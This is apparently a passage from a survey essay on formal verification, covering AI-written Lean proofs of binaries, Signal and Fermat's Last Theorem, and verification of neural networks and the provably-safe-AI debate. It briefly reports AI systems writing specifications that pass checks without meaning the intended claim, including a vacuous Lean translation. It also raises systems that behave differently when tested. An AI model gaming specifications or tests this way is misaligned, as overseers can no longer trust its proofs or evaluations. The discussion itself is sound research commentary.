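Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder x86 binaries are to verify. Before a plain C program reaches its main function, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. This start-up code includes a string comparison, which takes 14 instructions with 4 branches on RISC-V with musl. The version that glibc picked for Leip's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps.

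Leip's team started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a Lean proof covering a run of one x86 program, with glibc built in, from launch to exit. They proved that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. The theorem doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, and in that case it only limits what the program can have done, such as what it can have printed. It assumes one particular processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory.

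*AlphaProof Code*, from Google DeepMind (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), meets a more demanding specification. It proves security properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app, as compiled for ARM processors. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. A person guides one AI agent in writing the specification. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification.

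The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) say over three million in the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. Nobody needs to read those lines, but the result also rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, which is three times the length of seL4's C code. The theorem covers only a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

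### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful comparison because its specification fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Mathematicians at Imperial College London, led by Kevin Buzzard, began formalizing it in Lean in 2024 and expected the work to take years. In August 2026, Claude formalized the proof in 11 days.

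Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof with 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of Lean, about 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally told the AI agents what to work on first. Two independent programs checked the finished proof, and one of them confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

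The proof follows Wiles's argument closely, in a simplified version that Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had written up. In outline:

1. Suppose a solution exists. From it one can build an elliptic curve (a curve with an equation of the form y² = a cubic in x) known as the Frey curve.
2. A theorem of Mazur shows that a certain algebraic object attached to this curve, its mod p representation, does not break into smaller pieces.
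3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form.
4. A theorem of Ribet then turns this into a modular form of a particular kind (weight 2 and level 2). No such form exists, so neither does the solution.

Claude proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs. It also adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and one other project. The agents had to find many steps within the outline themselves. On the fifth day, for example, one approach to a step in Mazur's argument got stuck, and an agent replaced it with an algebraic method due to Milnor. Some of the agents' own lemmas were false as first written. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and these reviews caught several of the false lemmas early.

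Even with an outline in the literature, the agents lost track of the project in the first attempts and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the theorem statements and their dependencies. Each agent could then prove one statement and rely on the others without reading their proofs.

The run used about six billion output tokens, which is expensive but costs far less than 20 years of an expert's time. Smaller results are now much cheaper. In a separate experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

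### What does a checked proof show?

Almost everyone accepts that these proofs are valid, but people disagree about whether the theorems mean what they are taken to mean. That is easy to settle for Fermat's Last Theorem and much harder for a theorem about a messaging app.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, divide the problem in two. One danger is a formal model that doesn't match the code. In a benchmark they describe, researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of the Raft protocol as implemented in etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of Raft, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's implementation. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

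The other danger is proving a theorem that differs from the intended claim. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true, and Lean will accept a proof of the translated claim. In another study they cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

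Kleppmann's point about nonsense therefore holds for proofs but not for definitions. An agent working only to finish may write a bad specification, because that can make the proof easier.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would like people to say which property was proved about which program instead of calling software "formally verified". When researchers called seL4 or CompCert formally verified, readers could assume that the theorem was substantial, because the researchers had spent years on it and their reputations depended on it. Other researchers also reviewed those theorems and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine.

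The label has already caused confusion. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced an effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug in the system became known, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

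Keles regards proofs about machine code as an improvement, since one model of a processor serves every programming language. But that model still has to be right, and so does the model of Linux. Such models are usually checked by testing. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) built testing into their method. Their AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, including details such as how C's unsigned numbers wrap around when they get too large. Each copy must agree with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before any agent tries to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviews the result. By November 2026, this process had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of those bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

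The no-crash theorems look fairly safe from these objections. Their specification is short, much the same for all 239 entry points, and taken from existing tests, so the main risk is an error in the machine model. The Signal theorems cover much more, so a reader has to trust more definitions.

### Do the provers need structure that people wrote?

The seL4 and CompCert proofs followed the designers' reasons for thinking the code worked. Claude evidently didn't need the designers to explain their code. The project took a few weeks, which is too short for the developers of 123 libraries to do that, and most of the code was written years earlier.

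But the code already contained much of its programmers' reasoning. A programmer who writes a loop over a buffer also writes the test that stops it at the end, and that test is most of the invariant. Compiling removes the variable names but keeps the loops, functions and checks. (Claude wrote patches, so it presumably had the source code as well.) With Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents had an outline that mathematicians had spent decades refining. In both cases, people had supplied much of the proof skeleton, meaning the main lemmas and case splits.

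In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) asked AI agents for the fastest possible program for FizzBuzz, a children's counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3 and "Buzz" replaces multiples of 5. The agents wrote and tuned 1,053 lines of x86 assembly code. One Lean theorem covers every byte that the program prints, on up to 64 threads. The program produced 334 gigabytes per second in its slowest run, compared with a reported human record of 224.

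So the structure doesn't have to come from a person. But this was an easy test, because FizzBuzz repeats its pattern every 15 numbers and the agents that wrote the code were also trying to verify it, which gave them good reason to write code they could explain.

Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project, where the argument already existed, with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. AI systems can therefore find the idea of a proof as well as fill in its details. They might do the same for a trained network, much as a short proof followed after a computer found the formula for the largest of six numbers.

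For trained weights, though, nobody knows in advance whether there is a short reason why the network behaves correctly. A proof that the software running a neural network never crashes should be feasible, since that software is ordinary code. But the proof would treat the weights as data and would not show whether the network's answers are right.

A theorem about the answers has to deal with the weights themselves, and the length of the proof may not be the obstacle. At 33 lines of proof per weight, a network with a billion weights would need about 33 billion lines, some 180 times the output of the Anthropic and Theorem project. That might be possible if costs keep falling, but nobody knows what those 33 lines would contain. A function in a program usually has a task that can be stated separately, such as copying n bytes and leaving the rest of memory alone, and the proof of the whole program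 can use that statement without referring to the function's code again. Nobody has written down such a task for a single weight.

Without statements of this kind, a prover may have to split the proof into cases. In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases, so if proof labour became a thousand times cheaper, the same budget would cover a network with about ten more ReLUs.

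## What has been proved about neural networks with proof assistants?

Researchers have used proof assistants to prove theorems about network architectures, about the software that trains and runs networks, and about individual trained networks. Only the theorems about individual networks depend on the weights, and most of these theorems come from automatic verifiers, which work through cases without relying on any explanation of what the network has learned.

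### Theorems that hold for any weights

A transformer's attention layer usually runs several copies of the attention step, called heads, in parallel and adds their outputs. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) study how many heads a transformer needs to compute a given function. Their transformer has one attention layer and no MLP layer. It takes n bits and a fixed query token as input, and outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of the numbers at the query token exceeds a threshold.

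The proof relies on every input being 0 or 1. The weight that a head gives to position i is an exponential, but it takes only two values, so one can write it as a constant plus a multiple of xᵢ. The same goes for that weight times the vector's contribution to the final score. Softmax divides one sum by another, so each head adds a fraction of this form to the score:

    (a₁x₁ + ... + aₙxₙ + b) / (c₁x₁ + ... + cₙxₙ + d)

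Each head's denominator is always positive, so multiplying the score by all H denominators doesn't change its sign. The result is a polynomial of degree at most H. So H heads can compute a function only if some polynomial of degree at most H is positive exactly where the answer is "yes".

Parity is the question of whether the number of ones is odd. Averaging the polynomial over all inputs with k ones gives a polynomial in k of no higher degree. Its sign alternates as k goes from 0 to n, so it crosses zero n times and has degree at least n. Parity therefore needs at least n heads, and Viswanathan and colleagues also construct a solution with exactly n heads.

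OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems in about nine and a half hours from a single prompt, though people had put considerable work into stating the question. The Lean proofs came afterwards. The question came from an experiment on a trained transformer, in which parity was hard to read from any single attention head but easy to read from all of them together. The theorem explains why one head could not have been enough. It doesn't predict which weights training will find, and it allows vectors of any length.

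Hopfield networks, an older design for storing patterns, have a similar kind of theorem. Each unit has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1, and the weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ). Units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total input hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ. The network's energy is −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ. Because the energy falls by 2|hᵢ| whenever unit i flips, and there are finitely many states, the network must eventually settle. Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk formalized arguments of this kind in Lean in 2025, and George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, prove similar results in their own library. Again, the theorem holds for every choice of symmetric weights, so it doesn't show whether a particular network stores the right patterns.

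### Software that trains and runs networks

Training software computes gradients and uses them to adjust each weight to reduce the error. In 2017 Selsam, Liang and Dill built Certigrad, a training system in Lean, and proved that its gradients are correct on average, even for networks that use randomness. It trained an autoencoder about as well as the standard library TensorFlow.

TorchLean lets people write neural networks in Lean in the style of PyTorch, the most common library for training them. People usually export a PyTorch network to another format before verifying it, and the exported network may differ from the one that runs. TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, each defined once in Lean, and both the training code and the verifier use that graph. Lean can evaluate the same graph with exact real numbers, with 32-bit floating-point numbers or with intervals.

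The main theorem about training is that backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, returns the true derivative of any such graph if each operation has a correct derivative rule. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so the theorem needs side conditions there. The proof for the whole graph is built from proofs for its operations, just as CompCert's proof is built from proofs for its passes.

Rounding takes more work because Lean's trusted core can't reason about the language's built-in floating-point numbers. So George and colleagues wrote their own bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic and proved that each basic operation gives the exact answer, rounded, as long as nothing overflows. This model is slow. In one comparison, a step in refining a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. For speed, TorchLean can also call code on graphics processors,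 but nobody has proved that code correct, so it is part of the trusted base.

The case studies that say something about trained weights are small:

- A classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits, with no hidden layer, gets 349 of 360 test images right. Lean certifies that 318 keep the right answer if every input number changes by up to 0.02.
- On 30 verification problems for a larger digit classifier, TorchLean's interval method proves none and its linear bounds prove 6. An external tool reports 13, which count as TorchLean results only once Lean has rechecked them. The checked runs also use Lean's fast built-in numbers, so they still depend on trusting its arithmetic.
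- For networks that approximate solutions of physical equations, TorchLean bounds how far the output is from satisfying the equation.

TorchLean also runs GPT-style language models. It precisely defines their operations, such as attention, which can expose a bug that lets later tokens influence earlier outputs. It has no theorem about what text such a model will generate.

### Bounds on average error

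MLCert, which Bagnall and Stewart published in 2019, uses Rocq to prove how well a trained network will do on new data. The standard argument for such bounds is statistical. Suppose training could have produced any of N networks, and the one it did produce makes errors on some fraction of m randomly drawn examples. Then:

    probability that (true error > observed error + ε)  ≤  N · e^(−2mε²)

If the examples played no part in training, N is 1. With 10,000 such examples, the true error of a network of any size is at most 2 percentage points above the observed error, with a probability of more than 99.9%. If the training examples are used instead, N is 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a network with 10,000 weights of two bits each, because it could be any of that many networks. Even a margin of 10 percentage points then requires about 700,000 examples.

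These theorems apply to trained networks, but they are about average performance. They assume that future inputs come from the same source as the examples, and a network can have an excellent bound even if it fails badly on a few rare inputs.

A proof about every input in some range has to use the network's weights. Brucker and Stell (2023) import trained feedforward networks into Isabelle and prove properties of them there. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), this and similar attempts in Rocq and Imandra (a prover used in finance) all had trouble scaling and supported only three kinds of operation, whereas PyTorch has about 3,500. The alternative is to run an automatic verifier outside the proof assistant.

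### How an automatic verifier works

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

    z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂       f₁ = ReLU(z₁)
    z₂ = x₂ − x₁        f₂ = ReLU(z₂)
    y  = 2f₂ − f₁

Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1 and the specification is that y stays below 1.5. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input with y ≥ 1.5, and tries to show that none exists.

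1. **Intervals.** The cheapest method finds a range for each number in turn. Here z₁ lies between 0 and 3, and z₂ between −1 and 1. So f₁ lies between 0 and 3, f₂ between 0 and 1, and y between −3 and 2. The bound of 2 is too weak because it combines f₂ = 1 with f₁ = 0, which can't happen together.
2. **Linear bounds.** These keep track of how each number depends on the inputs. Since z₁ is never negative, f₁ = z₁. For f₂ the verifier uses the top edge of the triangle described earlier, f₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Substituting gives y ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁, which is at most 1. This is enough.
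3. **Splitting.** Linear bounds are often too loose, as they were for the network that computes max(x, y). The verifier then picks a neuron that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately. If the second neuron is off, y = −f₁, which is at most 0. If it is on, y = 2(x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ + x₂) = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1.

In a larger network, the verifier computes new bounds after each split and splits again wherever they are still too weak. The search ends when the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, runs many cases at once on a graphics processor and automatically adjusts its linear bounds to make them as tight as possible.

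### What a certificate contains

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. When a verifier reports that none exists, a user has to trust a large program that is optimised for speed and usually uses floating-point arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the first method for a verifier that splits cases in this way to produce a certificate that another program can check, and applies it to the verifier Marabou.

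The certificate is a tree of the splits, with a list of multipliers for each final case. For the case above in which the second neuron is on, the multipliers could be:

    −1 × (2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0)
     2 × (x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0)
     1 × (2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0)
     1 × (f₁ − z₁ = 0)         the first neuron is always on
    −2 × (f₂ − z₂ = 0)         the second neuron is on in this case
    ─────────────────────
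     x₂ − 4x₁ − y = 0

But x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at least 0, and a counterexample would need y to be at least 1.5. The left side is then at most −0.5, so it can't equal 0, and this case contains no counterexample. The checker only has to add up the equations, insert the bounds, look at the sign, and confirm that the splits cover every possibility. A classical theorem, the Farkas lemma, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. (Real certificates also contain lemmas that tighten the bound on a single neuron.)

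A proved checker can examine the output of an unproved neural network verifier, as CompCert does for register allocation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that verifying the verifier itself is usually intractable. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker in Imandra for the certificates produced by the verifier Marabou. The checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its central step, the use of the Farkas lemma, is sound. They also proved some other properties of the checker, but not yet its complete correctness. It is slower than the original C++ checker.

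A solver finds the multipliers in such a certificate from the weights alone, so nobody has to explain how the network works. The multipliers don't correspond to anything the network's designers or users would recognise. This makes the certificate quite unlike seL4's invariants, or the bounds that Gross and colleagues derive from an explanation of how a small transformer works.

According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found that many of the stored lemmas play no part in the final proof. Removing them made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but proof size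 can still be exponential in the worst case.

### What verifiers can handle now

The verification community holds an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on. The main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks vary greatly in size:

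| Benchmark | Weights | Input numbers that vary | What the tool has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Whether the advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Whether rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Whether an image keeps its class under tiny changes |
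| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The same |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | The same |

Most of the image problems are about local robustness, the claim that changing each pixel of a given image by up to a small number ε never changes the network's answer. The specification takes the correct label for that image from a dataset, so it doesn't need to define what a cat looks like. The claim covers only that image and these small changes to it.

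The properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark are more informative. Its 45 networks, of 300 neurons each, advise an aircraft whether and how to turn. One property is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. People could write this property down because the five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. When researchers first verified these networks, single problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The time limit is now 116 seconds per problem.

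The 94% is a success rate on selected benchmarks, not on networks in general. Researchers, including some of the teams that build the tools, propose the benchmarks, and the participants vote on which ones belong in the main track. Some proposers also filter their problems. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, leaves out images for which a simple method already finds a proof or a standard attack finds a counterexample. Its networks have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that takes the list as input.

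Results for whole test sets give a better idea of the limits. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be provably robust. One of them classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% are still classified correctly under any change of up to 2/255 of each pixel's range. A comparable network classifies 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% provably remain correct under changes of up to 8/255. Across six such networks, 5% of the verification problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

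The competition doesn't yet require certificates, though its organisers call this a long-term goal. The organisers catch a false claim of safety only if the right answer is known in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. By that test, α,β-CROWN made one mistake, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded mistakes. Two researchers built it in two months by having Claude write the code. As AI systems write more of these tools, certificates will matter more, because a user can check a certificate without knowing anything about the tool that produced it.

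### From a network to the system it controls

People usually care more about what a network's output causes than about the output itself. Daggitt and colleagues connect the two with a tool called Vehicle. Users write the network's specification once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for Marabou, and definitions for Agda, Rocq, Isabelle or Imandra. They then use the proof assistant to prove properties of the rest of the system.

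Their first example is a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. At each step:

    new wind      =  wind + change
    new position  =  position + velocity + new wind
    new reading   =  new position + sensor error
    new velocity  =  velocity + network(new reading, old reading)

The network's specification is that, for readings s (new) and s′ (old) between −3.25 and 3.25:

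    | network(s, s′) + 2s − s′ |  <  1.25

To see why this is enough, write p and p′ for the car's current and previous positions. The car moved by p − p′ in the last step, and in the next step it moves by that amount again, plus the network's correction and the change in the wind:

    next position  =  2p − p′ + network(s, s′) + change

The specification requires the network's output to differ from −2s + s′ by less than 1.25. The readings s and s′ are the positions p and p′ plus sensor errors, so the positions cancel. The remaining terms are at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 from the sensor, less than 1.25 from the network and at most 1 from the wind, so they total less than 3. If the road extends 3 units to each side, the car is still on it. The next reading is then between −3.25 and 3.25, so the specification applies again, and by induction the car never leaves the road. Tools that simulate a network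 and its surroundings together can usually give guarantees for only a few hundred steps.

The invariant here is about the car, and a person found it by thinking about wind and position. The proof requires only that the network's output stay close to the formula s′ − 2s, which would itself work as a controller.

The second example is a device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and takes as input the current drug concentration and four facts about the patient. Marabou shows that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines then shows that the concentration stays within the limit after any number of doses, provided the doses are far enough apart and a simple model of how the body absorbs the drug is correct. The specification covers only safety, so a device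 that never gave the patient any vancomycin would satisfy it, just as the abstract seL4 scheduler may always idle.

Both proofs treat the network as an unknown function and take as an axiom (in Isabelle, an assumption) that it meets its specification. Marabou and Vehicle must therefore be trusted, although Daggitt and colleagues expect that checked certificates could eventually replace the axiom. They deliberately keep the weights out of the proof assistant, partly because of the problems with scale, and say they know of no practical control system whose proof requires reasoning about a network's internal structure. That seems right for these two examples, where the inputs are measured quantities and a person can state what the network must do in one inequality.

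## Why has no trained model had a proof like seL4's?

The most common explanation for the lack of a proof like seL4's is that nobody has written an inequality stating what a language model has to do, like the one for the network in the crosswind example. Other explanations include the way training produces weights, the lack of separate parts, the errors that large models make, their size and frequent retraining, and a shortage of money. Most of these obstacles look practical, meaning that more labour and computing power could remove them.

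### What would the theorem say?

The people who wrote seL4's abstract specification knew what they wanted the kernel to do. For a network, the difficulty depends on the property:

    collision avoidance:  at every time t, distance(aircraft, intruder) ≥ d
    accuracy:             average of score(x, network(x)) over inputs x from D  ≥  b
    no harm:              for every prompt x, harm(the world after network(x)) = 0

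*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write specifications like the first one. That specification needs a model of how the two aircraft move, which physics provides, but it doesn't need a definition of success for every component. Similarly, one can state what it means for a self-driving car to be safe even if one can't define correctness for the part that recognises pedestrians.

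Gross and colleagues use the accuracy specification. The score can be any precisely defined measure, and D is a stated distribution of inputs. For their small transformers, D gives every sequence of four numbers the same probability. For a language model, D would have to describe what people will type in the future, and computing the score would require correct answers to compare with the model's.

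The last specification uses a function called "harm" that nobody can define. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's situation, so the theorem would need a very detailed model of the world. The specification could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but proving that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

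A proxy gets around some of this. For example, one could train a second network on people's judgements and require that it rate every reply as harmless, which is a precise statement about two tables of weights. But a proof of that statement would not rule out harmful replies that the second network mistakenly rates as harmless, and optimising a chatbot to satisfy the requirement would tend to produce such replies. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

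The best reply is that seL4 doesn't meet this standard either. Its theorem doesn't rule out harm, since a weapon could run on seL4 without violating the specification. A fairer comparison would be with a proof of a narrow property, such as that a language model never prints a particular password that appears in its prompt. This property takes one line to specify and needs no model of the world. (The model could still leak the password by spelling it backwards, and most narrow specifications have similar gaps.) Nobody has proved even this property for a full-size language model, so the lack of a specification can't be the whole explanation.

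A system may also satisfy several narrow properties without producing the result people want. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a test of AI agents that carry out transactions for users. In that test, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

More proof work can't overcome the obstacle to proving a property as broad as "does no harm", because it can't settle what the words mean. People can write specifications for narrow properties, but those are difficult to prove for other reasons.

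### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about broad properties anyway. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check (a checker for one proof system, MetaMath, takes about 300 lines of Python), so people could accept proofs from an AI system they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys agreed rules, and DNA synthesis machines that operate only with a proof of safety.

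Dalrymple and colleagues add an argument against relying on tests, which are informative only if the test inputs resemble the ones the system will meet later. A system might also detect that it is under test and behave differently. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposed alternative has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world
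- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, similarly holds that testing can find failures but cannot show that whole classes of problems are absent. It takes cryptography as its example, where researchers turned vague ideas into precise definitions and then built mechanisms to satisfy them.

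Critics object that a proof covers only a model of the world. Cars don't come with a proof that they will never crash, because such a proof would depend on what other drivers do and what the sensors miss. The DNA machine is a harder case. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, suggests that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The number is rhetorical, but even Dalrymple and colleagues concede that perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of human cells, which someone has to measure. More generally, the talk argues that the framework only moves the problem, because developers have to argue that the world model is accurate instead of arguing that the AI system is safe.

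One of several replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the guarantee can account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which has to come at least partly from observation.

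People's behaviour is hard to predict, so another reply is that the world model can allow a whole range of behaviours, all of which the proof must then cover. seL4's proof treats user programs this way. The approach works well when the property should hold whatever people do, but badly for ruling out harmful advice, since some reader could misuse almost any advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a guarantee has to cover every plan, but an attacker needs only one that works. People also may not be able to inspect an accurate model inside an AI system. The paper's most convincing reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

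The two sides disagree less about trained weights than this suggests. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". They would use networks to discover algorithms, have AI systems rewrite the algorithms as ordinary code, and prove things about the code. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk, describes a toy example in which an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and produced a Python program that did the same. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the program's algorithm adds all numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so it doesn't show that the network would add every pair of numbers correctly.

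Researchers still disagree about how far rewriting networks as code can go. Tegmark and Omohundro say that the code need not perform worse, because the advantage of networks lies in learning, not execution. *Formal Verification is Overrated* expresses doubt that explicit software can match machine learning at what it does best. A toy example of addition doesn't settle the question for systems like language models.

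Dalrymple later directed a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The original hope was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on this had become less likely. The programme now builds tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and will apply them first to cybersecurity. In the talk, the critic also favours verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

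### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The seL4 and CompCert proofs started from the designers' reasons for thinking their code was correct. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have such an argument. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, doesn't start from one, and the network it produces comes with no invariants, comments or variable names.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. Computers have finitely many states, so by Gödel's completeness theorem a safety property without a proof must have a way to fail. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) seems to suggest otherwise. It proves that any sound formal system fails to verify some instances, even with more computing power, because they contain more information than the system can capture.

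Neither argument is much use for a particular network. If a network's inputs have bounded length and a program can check its outputs, then running it on every possible input and checking each output is a proof, but for a language model that proof would be impossibly long. No one knows whether a large network has a much shorter one.

The best reply is that people and programs can find reasons after training. Myrisiotis did this for the machine-found formula for the largest of six numbers. Ammann describes another approach for neural networks that control physical systems, such as a power grid. A direct proof that the grid stays stable may be intractable. Instead, one looks for a Lyapunov function V, a quantity that falls at every step, as the energy of a Hopfield network does when a unit flips:

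    V(state) > 0                     for every state except the target
    V(next state) < V(state)         for every state except the target

Writing V by hand may be hopeless, but researchers can train a second network to serve as V and then check the two conditions. Checking V takes much less computation than finding it. A V that passes works like an invariant, even though nobody has explained how the controller makes its decisions.

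This approach needs a precise goal, such as stability, and a model of how the system moves. The missing reasons are therefore a practical obstacle for controllers, but nobody knows whether compact reasons exist for language models.

### Layers are not modules

Each of CompCert's passes has its own theorem, so a person can prove one pass correct without looking inside the others. Dividing a proof also makes it much easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. A blind search for a proof of length 2n takes about 2²ⁿ attempts, but two separate proofs of length n take only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about a trillion attempts compared with two million.

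A transformer's layers don't divide the work this way. Each token has a list of numbers, every layer adds its output to these lists, and any later layer can use anything in them. Nobody has stated what must be true of the numbers before a layer runs or after it finishes. The seL4 team had to rule out stray writes to shared data, but a transformer works by having every layer write to the shared lists.

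But a proof can succeed without clean modules. The parts of seL4 are entangled too, and the team still proved its invariants, though the entanglement made this laborious.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a method, which they credit to Seshia and coauthors, that does not need stated interfaces. A program infers how to divide the system and writes a contract for each part, such as "if the inputs lie in this set, the outputs lie in that one". Verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer already produce contracts of this kind, although the bounds tend to loosen with depth. Researchers can also try to train networks that divide more cleanly into parts. A proof takes more work without modules, but it is not ruled out.

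### When the exact theorem is false

seL4's C code was not exactly right at first, but its programmers fixed the defects that the proof exposed, and the final theorem is about the corrected code.

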